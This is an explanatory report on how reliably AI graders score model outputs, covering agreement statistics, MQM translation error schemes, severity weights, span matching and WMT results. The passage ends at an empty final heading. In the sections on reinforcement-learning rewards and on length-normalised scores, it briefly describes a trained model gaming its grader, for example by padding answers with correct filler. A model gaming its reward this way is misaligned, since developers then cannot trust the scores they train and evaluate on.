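# Reliability of AI-generated grades for model outputs and of smaller scorers trained on them

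## What AI graders do and why smaller scorers are trained on their grades

An AI grader is a language model that developers prompt to assess the output of another model, or sometimes its own. Researchers mostly call this "LLM-as-a-judge". The output might be a translation, a chatbot's reply or a page of search results. Developers turned to AI graders because human grading is slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which count the words an output shares with a reference text, work badly when many different answers are acceptable.

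The most capable language models are expensive to run millions of times. Many developers therefore collect a large set of grades from one such model (the strong grader, or "teacher") and train a smaller model on them. This smaller model (the distilled scorer, or "student") then does the daily grading. Its reliability depends on how good the teacher's grades were and how many of the teacher's mistakes it learned.

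AI grading spread quickly in research. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, found that under 1% of text-generation papers at four language-processing conferences used it before 2023, compared with 46% in 2025. Human evaluation was used in 43% of the 2025 papers. Language models did the counting, and people checked a sample. Evidence from outside research is more limited. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed developers of agents, systems in which a language model uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Of the 31 who answered the question on evaluation for a deployed or pilot system, 52% used an AI grader and 74% used human checking.

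### One answer, graded three ways

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what temperature water boils at on the summit of Mont Blanc, and why. The chatbot replies, "About 85 °C, because the air is colder up there. Pasta therefor takes longer to cook." The temperature is right, but the reason is wrong, because the boiling point is lower there due to lower air pressure. The reply also misspells "therefore".

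A grader can give this answer a holistic score, say 6 out of 10. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a typical prompt, which tells the grader to write out its reasoning and then rate the response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. A clear answer with a false explanation can get the same 6 as a correct answer that nobody can follow, so the score doesn't show which problem the answer has.

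The grader can also state a preference between two replies. Given the same reply and a rival that reads "About 85 °C, because air pressure falls with height", it should pick the rival. With preferences, nobody has to decide what a 6 means, but a grader may favour whichever answer comes first. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) ran every pair in both orders and counted a changed verdict as a tie.

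The grader can instead list the errors. Here the list has two entries: "because the air is colder up there", a factual error of major severity, and "therefor", a spelling error of minor severity. Each entry is called an error annotation, and the text it marks is called a span. Under a prompt for grading translations in *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026), the grader must copy the faulty words exactly, name a category, rate the severity as minor, major or critical, and return an empty list if it finds no errors. The prompt is based on Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme from translation assessment, which is still the field where researchers have documented this kind of grading best. A list takes longer to produce than a number, but a person can check it entry by entry.

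These forms of grading can be combined. A developer can add a reference answer to the prompt, which helps when the grader may not know the facts. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) have their grader list every critical failure in a set of how-to instructions, meaning any flaw that would stop the reader from reaching the goal, and then reduce the list to a yes or no on whether there are any.

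### Where the grades go

The most visible use of AI graders is in benchmarks. MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard-Auto and WildBench, all public tests of language models, use them because the answers are free text and there is no answer key.

Companies also grade the output of live products. In *SAGE*, Le, Lu and colleagues (2026) rate how well LinkedIn search results fit the query on a scale from 0 to 4. They decided against preferences because the product needs thresholds. It fills the page with results that score 3 or 4 and suppresses those that score 0 or 1, whereas a preference would pick a winner even from a page of bad results. Some of the agent developers whom Pan and colleagues interviewed send an expert the answers that get a low confidence score from a grader, along with a random sample of the others.

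The remaining use of AI graders is to supply scores for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and shifts towards those that score well. Chang and colleagues use one grader both for a benchmark of 7,000 procedures and as a training reward. Grading mistakes are probably most dangerous in training, because it pushes the model towards any kind of output that the grader overrates. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a paper on grading mathematical solutions written by people, links pairwise comparison with collecting preferences, and single scores with rewards, rubric marking and feedback to learners.

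All of this requires many grades. LinkedIn wants more than ten million a day, and Le and colleagues put the cost of their strong grader at 92 times that of the smaller model they trained on its grades. A large model that writes out its reasoning is also too slow for frequent large test runs. Chang and colleagues add that results are hard to reproduce when they depend on a commercial model accessed through an interface, whereas anyone can download an open smaller model and rerun the test. *SRR-Judge* (2026), a paper on search agents, calls distillation a central strategy for building compact graders and cites JudgeLM, a family of small models trained on a stronger model's verdicts, as an example.

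### Three questions that people run together

Calling an AI grader reliable can mean at least three things: that it gives the same grade when asked again, that its grades agree with those of competent people, or that a model trained on its grades keeps their accuracy rather than their errors. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) apply measurement theory from the social sciences to AI graders. That theory separates reliability, roughly the consistency of a measurement, from validity, which is whether it measures what it should. The paper argues that people have adopted AI graders before adequately checking either.

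A grader's repeatability can differ completely from its agreement with human judgement. A grader that gives every output a 7 is perfectly repeatable but useless. Another grader's scores might vary by a point or two each time and still, averaged over a few hundred outputs, follow human judgement closely.

A smaller scorer can agree closely with the AI grader it was trained on and still be much more or less accurate than that grader. Suppose the grader gives the right yes-or-no verdict on 80 of 100 answers, and the scorer matches the grader on 90. If all ten disagreements fall on answers the grader judged correctly, the scorer is right on 70. If all ten fall on the grader's mistakes, it is right on 90. If they are spread proportionally, with eight on the grader's correct verdicts and two on its mistakes, the scorer is right on 74. Only comparing the scorer's verdicts with people's can narrow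 this range.

### Putting a number on agreement

The usual statistics measure different things, as a small example shows. In this example, humans and two AI graders have scored five answers out of 100.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Grader A | 55 | 50 | 75 | 85 | 85 |
| Grader B | 45 | 40 | 65 | 75 | 75 |

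**Correlation** measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's version takes each score's distance from its own grader's average:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

A correlation of 1 means that the scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The correlation between the humans' scores and grader A's is $950/\sqrt{1000 \times 1100} \approx 0.91$.

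**Cohen's kappa** suits verdicts in categories, and it corrects for luck. Say humans fail 10 of 100 answers. A grader flags 9 of those ten, and also flags 9 of the 90 sound ones. It agrees with the humans on 9 + 81 = 90 answers, which sounds impressive until one notices that a grader that passes everything also agrees on 90. Kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two graders would reach if each kept its own rate of failing answers but chose them blindly:

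$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e = 0.10 \times 0.18 + 0.90 \times 0.82 = 0.756$, so kappa is $(0.90 - 0.756)/(1 - 0.756) \approx 0.59$. For the grader that passes everything, $p_e$ is 0.90 and kappa is zero. On ordered scales, people often use a weighted kappa. With linear weights on LinkedIn's five grades, grading a 4 as a 3 counts a quarter as much as grading it as a 0.

**Krippendorff's alpha** uses the same idea but works with any number of graders, missing grades and numerical scores. The formula is $1 - D_o/D_e$. For numerical scores, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between grades of the same answer, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two grades in the pool, whichever answers they belong to. Grader A differs from the humans by 5, 10, 5, 5 and 5 points, so $D_o$ is 40. $D_e$ is about 467, so alpha is 0.91.

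**Precision, recall and F1** measure how well a grader's list of errors matches a human's. Kappa suits this task badly because there is no way to count the places where both correctly reported no error. Suppose humans marked 8 errors in a text, the grader reported 10, and 6 of the reports match. Precision is the share of reports that are right, 6/10 = 0.60. Recall is the share of real errors that the grader found, 6/8 = 0.75. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75/(0.60 + 0.75) \approx 0.67$, and it is low if either of them is low. All three scores depend on what counts as a match, since two people may mark the same mistake with spans of different length.

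### Random and systematic error

Grader B in the table gives every answer exactly ten points less than grader A. Both have a correlation of 0.91 with the humans, because subtracting a constant from every grade doesn't change how far each grade is from the grader's average. A grader that was exactly ten points below the humans on every answer would even have a perfect correlation of 1. A grades some answers too high and others too low, so its errors cancel out, while B grades all five answers lower than the humans do, by ten points on average. Alpha is sensitive to this difference and falls from 0.91 for A to 0.73 for B.

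Psychometrics, the study of tests and ratings, calls a constant tendency of this kind "severity"; this report calls it harshness to avoid confusion with the severity of a single error. Harshness doesn't affect how a benchmark ranks models if the grader is equally harsh to all of them, but it can badly distort the results when there is a pass mark. If the mark is 80, A passes the same two answers as the humans, while B passes none.

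Averaging repeated gradings reduces random error but not systematic error. If a grader's score varies randomly by about 6 points each time, the average of nine gradings varies by about 2, but a ten-point offset stays at ten points however many gradings are averaged. Grader A scored the second answer ten points too low, and a single table cannot show whether that error was random or would recur every time. If it recurs every time, and for every answer of that kind, A has a blind spot, even though its average error is zero. A smaller scorer trained on many of a grader's scores can average out much of the random error, but it cannot distinguish the grader's consistent mistakes from correct grades.

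Yes-or-no verdicts go wrong in the same way. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader by how often it flags true failures and how often it flags sound answers. In the kappa example, these rates are 90% and 10%, so the grader reports $0.9 \times 10\% + 0.1 \times 90\% = 18\%$ failures where humans find 10%. Grading more answers would make the 18% estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

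### The human reference

Every check above treats the human grades as the truth, but they are not fully reliable. Krumdick and colleagues collected three expert verdicts on each of 1,200 answers to questions in finance, mathematics and reasoning. The experts were unanimous on 54% of the answers, and 14% were dropped because no usable consensus emerged. Dropping unclear cases is sensible, but the check then covers only cases that people find clear. Agreement is lower when people list errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that separate rounds of human annotation matched on the location of errors with an F1 of 0.51 at best. Some reference answers are written by AI, and these can be wrong too: Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench were wrong or badly reasoned.

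Some of the disagreement comes from poor instructions. In Chang and colleagues' pilot rounds, many annotators either flagged any departure from the reference procedure or missed obvious failures in smoothly written text. Agreement was low until better training material and a qualification test raised it. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, since sensible people can differ on whether a job that asks for two years' experience fits a search for "entry level".

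Le and colleagues treat the agreement between their experts as the practical ceiling for any grader. That is a fair rule of thumb, but a grader can score above it. Suppose two people each give the right yes-or-no verdict 80% of the time and err independently. They agree with each other on $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$ of answers. A flawless grader would agree with either of them on 80%, and would still appear to be wrong one time in five. Against the majority vote of three such people it would score about 90%, which is a reason to pay several annotators, though a vote does little to correct a mistake that all three share.

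A grader can also reveal errors in the human reference labels. Le and colleagues re-examined human labels wherever their strong grader disagreed, and often found that the grader had caught evidence deep in a long job posting that the reviewer had missed. They corrected these labels once an expert had confirmed the mistake. However, this method doesn't check answers on which the human and the grader made the same mistake, so each correction raises measured agreement while the shared errors still count as successes.

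## Choosing error types, severity levels and a scoring formula

How well a person and an AI grader agree on an answer depends partly on which error types their shared form lists, how many severity levels it allows, and how the entries are converted into a score. Translation companies have been making these choices since the 1990s, and most prompts that ask a language model to list translation errors start from MQM, the scheme that came out of that work.

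### Where MQM came from

At first, many companies had their own schemes for evaluating translations. Lommel, Burchardt and Uszkoreit (2013), in *Multidimensional Quality Metrics*, describe two that spread more widely, the LISA QA Model for software and its documentation and SAE J2450 for car service manuals. Companies also used both on texts in other fields because they had nothing else. A year later, Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt (2014), in *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)*, offered a framework instead of one fixed scheme. Because translation projects need different checks, each project picks the error types that matter to it from a shared catalogue. According to *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (2024), the volunteer MQM Council has developed the framework since 2016. WMT, the yearly evaluation campaign for machine translation, adopted it as its official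 method of human evaluation in 2021.

### The formula

Kim (2025), in *RUBRIC-MQM*, gives the default numbers. MQM has seven top-level error types, each with subtypes, and four severities. A neutral remark costs nothing, a minor error costs 1 point, a major error 5 and a critical error 25. Error types can carry weights too, normally all set to 1. The penalty for a text is the sum over its errors,

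$$P = \sum_i w_i\, m_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of the error's type and $m_i$ the points for its severity.

The arithmetic works on any text whose errors someone can list. Suppose a user asks a chatbot when Apollo 11 landed on the Moon and who was on board. The chatbot replies, "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1968, and the crew who were on it were Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin." The wrong year is a major error, since the landing was in 1969. Leaving out Michael Collins, who stayed in orbit, is a major omission. The clumsy phrase "the crew who were on it were" is a minor error. The penalty is 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 points.

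Another grader might find the same three errors but call the omission minor, because Collins never set foot on the Moon. Its total would be 7, and the 4-point difference is as large as if it had missed four minor errors. Two graders who find the same errors can therefore differ more in their scores than two who disagree about whether three clumsy phrases are present.

Adding a critical severity level makes such jumps bigger. If the designer counts a wrong date as critical, the same reply loses 31 points. WMT's version has no critical level. It gives a minor punctuation error a penalty of 0.1 and caps the total penalty for a sentence at 25. Five major errors reach that cap, so a sixth doesn't change the score.

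Length matters as well, since 11 points in one sentence are worse than 11 points in two pages. The documentation of translate5, a program for managing translations, gives the usual correction:

$$\text{score} = \max\!\left(0,\ \left(1 - \frac{P}{\text{number of words}}\right)\times 100\right)$$

The Apollo reply has 23 words and scores 52. It would score 70 if the omission were rated minor, and 0 if the date error were rated critical. A 230-word reply with the same three errors would score 95, or 97 with the omission rated minor. The European Parliament reduces these swings by dividing by the number of characters and counting any sample shorter than 1,500 characters as 1,500. The MQM Council also published a calibrated formula in April 2024, according to *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*. To use it, the people who commission the work first state how many penalty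 points per 1,000 words they will accept, which sets the scale.

Dividing the total penalty by length is riskier for chatbot answers than for translations. The source text largely determines a translation's length, but a chatbot can pad its answer with correct filler, which lowers its penalty per word. A developer who uses the score as a training reward should probably keep the raw total, or divide by a length that the model cannot influence.

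### Dropping the types

By 2025 WMT was collecting many of its human judgements with a shorter protocol, error span annotation (ESA). Annotators still mark each error and its severity, but they don't name its type. They then score the whole translation from 0 to 100, using the marked errors as guidance, so ESA needs no scoring formula.

Cost is the most likely reason for the move. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Prompts* that WMT's English–Russian annotators spent about 68 seconds on each segment in 2025, while the professional linguists hired for the study took a median of 14 minutes. The linguists used RATE, a protocol with error types, five severity levels and separate scores for accuracy and fluency. They were also much more thorough, so the gap doesn't show how much time the error types alone take. The WMT annotators marked only 12% of the errors the linguists listed,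 although 62% of their marks matched the linguists'. Another linguist found 47% of the listed errors, and 44% of that linguist's marks matched.

Anyone who checks an AI grader against ESA annotations has to allow for sparse human marking. Popov and colleagues found that every grader they tested had much lower precision on ESA data than on MQM data, and they think the sparse marking is the likely cause. If so, some of the apparent false alarms are real errors that the annotators did not mark.

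### From annotation guide to prompt

The first prompted versions of MQM, GEMBA-MQM (by Tom Kocmi and Christian Federmann) and AutoMQM (by Patrick Fernandes and colleagues), date from 2023. Both gave a language model short MQM-style instructions and a few annotated examples and had it list the errors in a translation. GEMBA-MQM used three examples and no reference translation.

Kim tested how accurately GPT-4o assigns GEMBA-MQM's error types and severity levels. She marked the relevant words in Chinese–English translations beforehand, so the model only had to label them. One test set held 1,000 segments, spread evenly over ten error types and over major and minor errors. GPT-4o labelled 64% of the segments major and 19% minor, and it labelled 43% as mistranslations when the true share was 10%. In a second set, half of the translations were perfect, and GPT-4o identified none of those as perfect.

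Kim suspects the fault comes from the prompt, which doesn't offer "no error" as a severity. Her test may also exaggerate the fault, since marking some words encourages a grader to find something wrong with them.

Her revised method, Rubric-MQM, replaces the labels "major" and "minor" with a score out of 100 for each error and describes in the prompt what the scores mean. This helped with severity, raising the share of "major" verdicts that were right from 62% to 76%. It didn't help with error types, where accuracy on the mixed set fell slightly, from 28% to 26%. With the new prompt, the model recognised 12% of the perfect translations, up from none, but still reported errors in the rest. On human-made reference translations, Rubric-MQM's scores correlated with people's holistic scores at up to 0.35, compared with 0.10 for GEMBA-MQM.

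### A list or a single score

Evidence is mixed on whether listing errors first leads to a better score. Popov and colleagues collected error lists and direct scores for 300 pairs of English–Russian translations. Their linguists agreed on which translation was better in 75% of pairs when the winner was determined by the errors they had marked, compared with 67% for their direct accuracy scores and 70% for their direct fluency scores. This favours the list, but the comparison is imperfect because the list covers both accuracy and fluency, while each direct score covers only one. The list did not consistently help AI graders. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the linguists' ranking in 66% of pairs with its error list and in 68% and 71% with its direct scores, while GPT-5.4 did slightly better with the list.

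MQM scores and holistic scores may not measure the same thing. In Kim's test on human-made translations, the two kinds of score, both given by people, had a correlation of only 0.16. The correlation was surely low partly because the translations were all good, so their scores had little room to vary.

If a developer only wants to rank systems, these results give little reason to produce a list of errors. Lists are more useful for repairing the text or for training a smaller scorer to locate errors as well as score.

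### How many types

Annotators rarely use most of the error types in a long list. In the linguists' annotations that Popov and colleagues collected, fluency errors and mistranslations made up about four fifths of the errors marked, and each of the other seven categories came up less than once per segment. AI graders also have trouble telling types apart, even when the types are explained. GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 28% to 30% when Kim added a definition and an example for each of her ten types.

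Naming error types may even distract a grader from finding errors. Popov and colleagues turned the annotation guides for MQM and ESA into prompts and measured how well the resulting error lists matched human ones. The ESA prompt, which has no error types, had the higher F1 with all four language models tested with both prompts and on all five further language pairs, though sometimes only slightly. With GPT-5.2, its F1 was 35.5, against 31.4 for the MQM prompt. But the prompts also differ in other ways. A brief RATE prompt that keeps a few types beat the ESA prompt in four of the eight comparisons between them, so a short list of types seems to do no harm.

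Other kinds of output need other error types, since a chatbot's answer cannot contain a mistranslation. One purpose of the *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group* at the W3C, the web standards body, is to update MQM for generative AI, but the group still focuses on translation. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) sorts factual errors by their apparent cause into six classes, including failed recall, fabrication and faulty reasoning. Three human raters agreed well on these classes, with a kappa of 0.83. A sensible rule for a new form is to include an error type only if somebody would respond to it differently than to the other types. For example, a developer might fix false dates by giving the model a search tool, but that would not fix clumsy sentences.

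Worked examples help more than definitions. Popov and colleagues added two fully annotated translations to their prompt, chosen to cover most error types and severities. F1 rose from 39.3 to 44.8 with GPT-5.2, and by about ten points with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Results varied more from run to run with only one example, and adding more than two changed little. Examples that several linguists had agreed on helped, but examples from WMT's quick annotations lowered F1 to 37.0, below the result with no examples.

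### How many severity levels

People and AI graders both find it harder to rate an error than to spot it. In Popov and colleagues' data, one linguist found 65% of the errors that another had rated major (4 or 5 on the five-level scale). The figure drops to 54% if we count only the errors that the first linguist rated 3 or higher. For GPT-5.4 it drops from 75% to 61%. So roughly one in six of the major errors found were rated trivial or slightly minor, and each of these ratings shifts a score by at least four points under the MQM weights.

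Some models exaggerate severity much more than others. Popov and colleagues report how many minor and major errors each grader listed per segment with the same prompt. At 1 point per minor error and 5 per major error, those counts come to about 9 points per segment for the linguists, 8 for Claude Opus 4.6, 12 for GPT-5.4 and 36 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A pass mark chosen for one of these graders may therefore not work for another.

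More levels might make the jumps smaller. Wang used the most, nine levels from 0 to 4 in steps of a half, to grade 21 open models on 10,000 factual questions. Each grade applies to the whole answer, not to each error. Level 1 is a wrong detail in an answer that is essentially right, level 2 a wrong claim that a typical reader would rely on, level 3 an answer built around a wrong central claim, and level 4 an answer with a substantial part invented. Wang gives a wrong year for a major event as an example of level 2, so the date in the Apollo reply, which counted as a major error above, falls in the middle of this scale.

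In a small pilot on 100 answers, one human rater could reliably tell apart six of the nine levels and seldom used the half steps. A larger study with three raters and 519 answers found an intraclass correlation of 0.66 for a single rater, meaning that about two thirds of the variation in the grades came from real differences between the answers. The figure for a single AI grader was 0.37.

Wang nevertheless warns against merging levels. *ERRORQUAKE* ranks models by how quickly their errors become rarer as severity rises. When Wang merged the nine levels into seven, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.43 with the original. With five levels, the correlation was 0.16. Wang concludes that users need all nine levels. The results could equally mean that the ranking is fragile, since it changes so much when levels that a rater can barely distinguish are merged. In Wang's favour, human and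 AI grades produced similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.89 across 15 models.

That argument concerns a special statistic about rare, severe errors. For everyday grading, three to five levels look safer, each defined by what would happen to a reader who relied on the answer. A single level can be enough, as in Chang and colleagues' grader for how-to instructions, which lists only critical failures. A lowest level for quibbles and doubtful cases is also useful. Popov and colleagues exclude RATE's level 1, "negligible or arguable", when they compute MQM scores, and a prompt for producing training data, described later, similarly discards weak errors.

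### Marking spans and omissions

If the grader must quote the faulty words, a program can check that they occur in the answer. If translate5 cannot reliably find a quotation in the text, it drops the error and logs it. This catches errors that the grader made up, but not cases where the grader marks correct words as faulty.

The exact boundaries of a span deserve less trust. In the Apollo reply, one grader might mark "1968" and another "on 20 July 1968", and both are useful. Popov and colleagues therefore count two spans as a match if they share even one character. When they gave credit only for the part that overlapped, the linguists' precision fell by about 6 points and the AI graders' by 14 to 20, because the AI graders marked longer spans.

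Omissions don't fit this form because there are no words to quote. A rule like translate5's, applied without an exception, will delete every omission from the list. The grader could instead quote the part of the question or source that the answer failed to cover, here "who was on board", or attach the error to a fixed "missing" marker at the end of the answer. Translation data offer little guidance on which works better. Popov and colleagues' linguists marked about one omission per hundred segments, whereas omissions are one of the most common faults in chatbot answers.

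A checklist avoids the problem, but an expert has to write one for every question. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, used biology questions that each came with a list of 1 to 22 things to look for. The grader checked for each item separately, so a missing item scored zero.

### Grading criteria together or apart

If one call to the model covers every criterion, a good impression on one may raise the scores on others (see the measurements in a later section). Separate calls prevent this but can cause other problems. Popov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 look for errors of meaning in one pass and all other errors in another. Joining the two lists raised recall from 51.5 to 54.8 but cut precision from 46.2 to 37.6, because the passes reported overlapping and conflicting errors. Having a model merge the lists restored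 precision but lost the extra recall. Both methods had a lower F1 than a single pass.

Dev and colleagues compared five ways of grading against a rubric:

- a single call with the experts' rubric;
- a single call with a rubric that a language model had rewritten in more detail;
- a separate yes-or-no call for each required item, with the results added up;
- a rubric that a model had split into weighted sub-criteria;
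- a prompt that DSPy, a program for tuning prompts, had optimised.

They tried these on 235 school essays, 596 responses to harmful requests (the HarmBench test), 48 biology answers and 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA. The graders were four OpenAI models and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all well behind current models. The table gives the average distance from the experts' grade, as a percentage of the scale, for two of the five graders.

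| Task and grader | Single rubric | Rewritten rubric | Item by item | Split criteria | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, GPT-4.1 | 13.4 | 13.1 | – | 13.6 | 20.2 |
| Essays, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 | 13.7 | – | 18.0 | 13.7 |
| HarmBench, GPT-4.1 | 9.8 | 43.6 | – | 23.5 | 46.9 |
| HarmBench, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.3 | 43.7 | – | 38.7 | 15.3 |
| Biology, GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 12.9 | 14.4 | – | 12.2 |
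| Biology, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3 | 25.8 | 15.5 | – | 25.1 |
| DNA orders, GPT-4.1 | 3.8 | 13.3 | 8.6 | – | 18.8 |
| DNA orders, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.0 | 5.2 | 8.1 | – | 18.8 |

Across all five graders and four tasks, the single rubric had the lowest error, or tied for it, in 15 of 20 cases. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The report's headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, is the single rubric's lead over weaker baseline graders, not over the other four methods. Those baselines were GPT-4.1 nano on the DNA orders and Prometheus, an older model that its developers had trained for grading, on HarmBench.

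Item-by-item grading helped the three smaller models on the biology answers, most of all Claude 3.5 Haiku, and hurt all five on the DNA orders. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to track many criteria at once. The poor results for split criteria are harder to interpret, because the weights were tuned on artificial examples and may have fitted them too closely.

The RAND comparison supports starting with one call and the experts' own rubric, and splitting the work only if a test on human-graded answers shows a gain. None of its five methods had the grader find errors and rate their severity, so a developer choosing between a rubric and an MQM-style error list will have to try both on the same answers.

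## Checking a grader's reported errors against human annotators

The obvious way to check a grader's list of errors is to see whether competent people mark the same mistakes in the same places. Strong graders do much worse on this check than when their scores are compared with human scores. The size of the gap depends on the rule for deciding whether two marks refer to the same error, and on how well the people agree with each other.

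### Deciding when two marks match

Take the chatbot's reply from the previous section: "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1968, and the crew who were on it were Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin." Suppose a person marks "1968" as a major factual error and "the crew who were on it were" as a minor error of style. A grader marks "on 20 July 1968" as a major factual error and "who were on it" as a major error of grammar. (The missing third astronaut has no words to mark, so this example leaves him out.) Most readers would say that the two lists agree about what is wrong with the reply. Their F1 can be anything from 0 to 1:

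| Rule for a match | F1 |
|---|---|
| Exactly the same words | 0 |
| Shared characters, with half credit if the severity differs | 0.36 |
| Any overlap, and the same type | 0.50 |
| Any overlap, and the same severity | 0.50 |
| Shared characters, ignoring severity | 0.59 |
| The shared part covers at least 80% of the shorter span | 1 |
| Any overlap | 1 |

In the second row, the person marked 32 characters and the grader marked 29, counting spaces. Both marked the 4 characters of "1968" with the same severity, which gives 4 points, and the 14 characters of "who were on it" with different severities, which gives 7. Precision is therefore 11/29, recall is 11/32, and F1 is 0.36.

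Each rule has a weakness. If the grader had marked the entire reply as one major error, its F1 under the "any overlap" rule would have been 0.67, even with each mark matched only once. The 80% rule would have given the same result, because the shorter span lies wholly inside the longer one. Counting characters lowers that F1 to 0.25, but it gives long errors more weight than short ones. A grader that marked only "1968", exactly as the person did, would score 0.22. One that marked only the clumsy phrase would score 0.93, although the wrong year is the more serious mistake.

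In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, an October 2026 study, researchers at Apple asked models to give the position of each error as character numbers. For every model, at least 80% of these positions didn't match the words the model had quoted. The researchers had to search the text for each quotation and use its first occurrence, which can be the wrong one if the words appear more than once.

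### Results from translation

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors marked by the submitted systems with human annotations in 16 language pairs. For 14 of those pairs, a second person had annotated the same translations. The scoring counted the characters marked as errors in both annotations, with half credit when the severity was wrong. The Apple study summarizes the results as 9–13% for the best automatic systems and 47% for humans.

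Lavie and colleagues report these figures, but the comparison is less straightforward than it sounds. The three main entries averaged 9.1%, 11.6% and 13.5%, so the range covers all three, with the best at the top. The 47% is more doubtful. On a like-for-like basis, using simple averages over the same 14 language pairs, the best entry scores 13% and the human figures come to 40%.

The averages also hide enormous variation. This table gives character F1, in per cent, for the second human and the two best entries:

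| Translation from English into | Second human | GemSpanEval | AIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maasai | 93 | 35 | 28 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78 | 21 | 5 |
| Ukrainian | 37 | 4 | 9 |
| Chinese | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| Japanese | 12 | 6 | 10 |

Human agreement was highest for Maasai, Egyptian Arabic, Serbian and Bhojpuri. Many of those translations were in the wrong dialect or script, or contained invented text. Annotators often marked them from end to end, and when two people both mark a whole paragraph, they agree on nearly every character. Without these four languages, the human average drops to 27% and GemSpanEval's to 10%. For Chinese and Japanese, where errors are small and scattered, the second human did only slightly better than AIP.

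Extra training did not solve the problem. GemSpanEval is a Gemma 3 model trained on several years of WMT annotations, and AutoLQA, which came last, is GPT-4o-mini trained on about 100,000 segments of its developers' own data. AIP used OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini without further training and had them insert numbered tags around each error, with empty tags for omissions. Its prompt asked for only the errors the model was sure of and the shortest possible spans, but its precision was only 10%. When the organisers calculated F1 for each translation and then averaged the scores, AIP moved clearly into first place, with 30% compared with GemSpanEval's 14%. The second human scored 72% by that method.

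Some of the low precision is probably due to the human annotations, since 14 of the 16 language pairs used the quick ESA protocol, whose annotators mark few errors, as the previous section described. The Apple study allows a comparison with MQM, a more thorough protocol. It tested four models with the human annotators' guidelines but no worked examples. The figures below are F1 on WMT's 2023 MQM annotations, with any overlap counting as a match. From the second row on, the severity or type must also agree.

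| | Two humans | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

These two models matched people almost as well as people matched each other on major errors and mistranslations. They fell far short of that on minor errors, and their agreement with people was close to zero on rarer types such as untranslated text. A developer looking for serious faults can accept a grader that misses comma errors. But according to the study, minor errors increasingly distinguish translation systems as the systems improve.

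The gap was wider on the 2025 WMT data, where all four models had an F1 of 0.30 or 0.31 for any overlap, compared with 0.45 for a second human. The clearest failure was in Egyptian Arabic, where about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. The instructions required a score of zero for the wrong variety. The human annotators followed them, and their scores agreed closely with each other, with an alpha above 0.90. The models gave these translations high scores because they were otherwise accurate, and alpha between models and humans was negative.

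A newer model, GPT-5.2, did better on easier material. For *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) had professionals annotate 225 machine-translated test questions in nine languages. With the 80% rule, GPT-5.2 reached an F1 of 0.55, compared with 0.23 for Mistral-Large, 0.15 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.13 for LLaMA-4. xCOMET-XXL, a smaller model built to mark translation errors, reached 0.28. GPT-5.2 found 44% of the errors that the professionals had marked, which, given its F1, implies that roughly 70% of its marks were right.

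The difference between 0.55 and the 13% from WMT doesn't show that the problem is nearly solved, because the matching rules differ, the WMT passages were chosen to be difficult, and GPT-5.2 had worked examples in its prompt. The result also varied from 0.34 to 0.78 between languages, each with only 25 items. Thellmann and colleagues used one annotator per language, so it is unknown how well a second professional would have done. Still, GPT-5.2 kept its lead over the other three models when Thellmann and colleagues counted shared characters instead, so the choice of model matters a good deal, and results for older models may understate what current ones can do.

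Thellmann and colleagues also found that oddities in the source text can cause disagreement that has little to do with skill. One English question said "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", and the German translation kept the mistake. Annotators may differ on whether to call this a translation error or attribute it to the original. Mistral-Large placed 14% of its marks on words linked to such oddities, compared with 8% for the human annotators and 6% for GPT-5.2.

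### Results from other kinds of output

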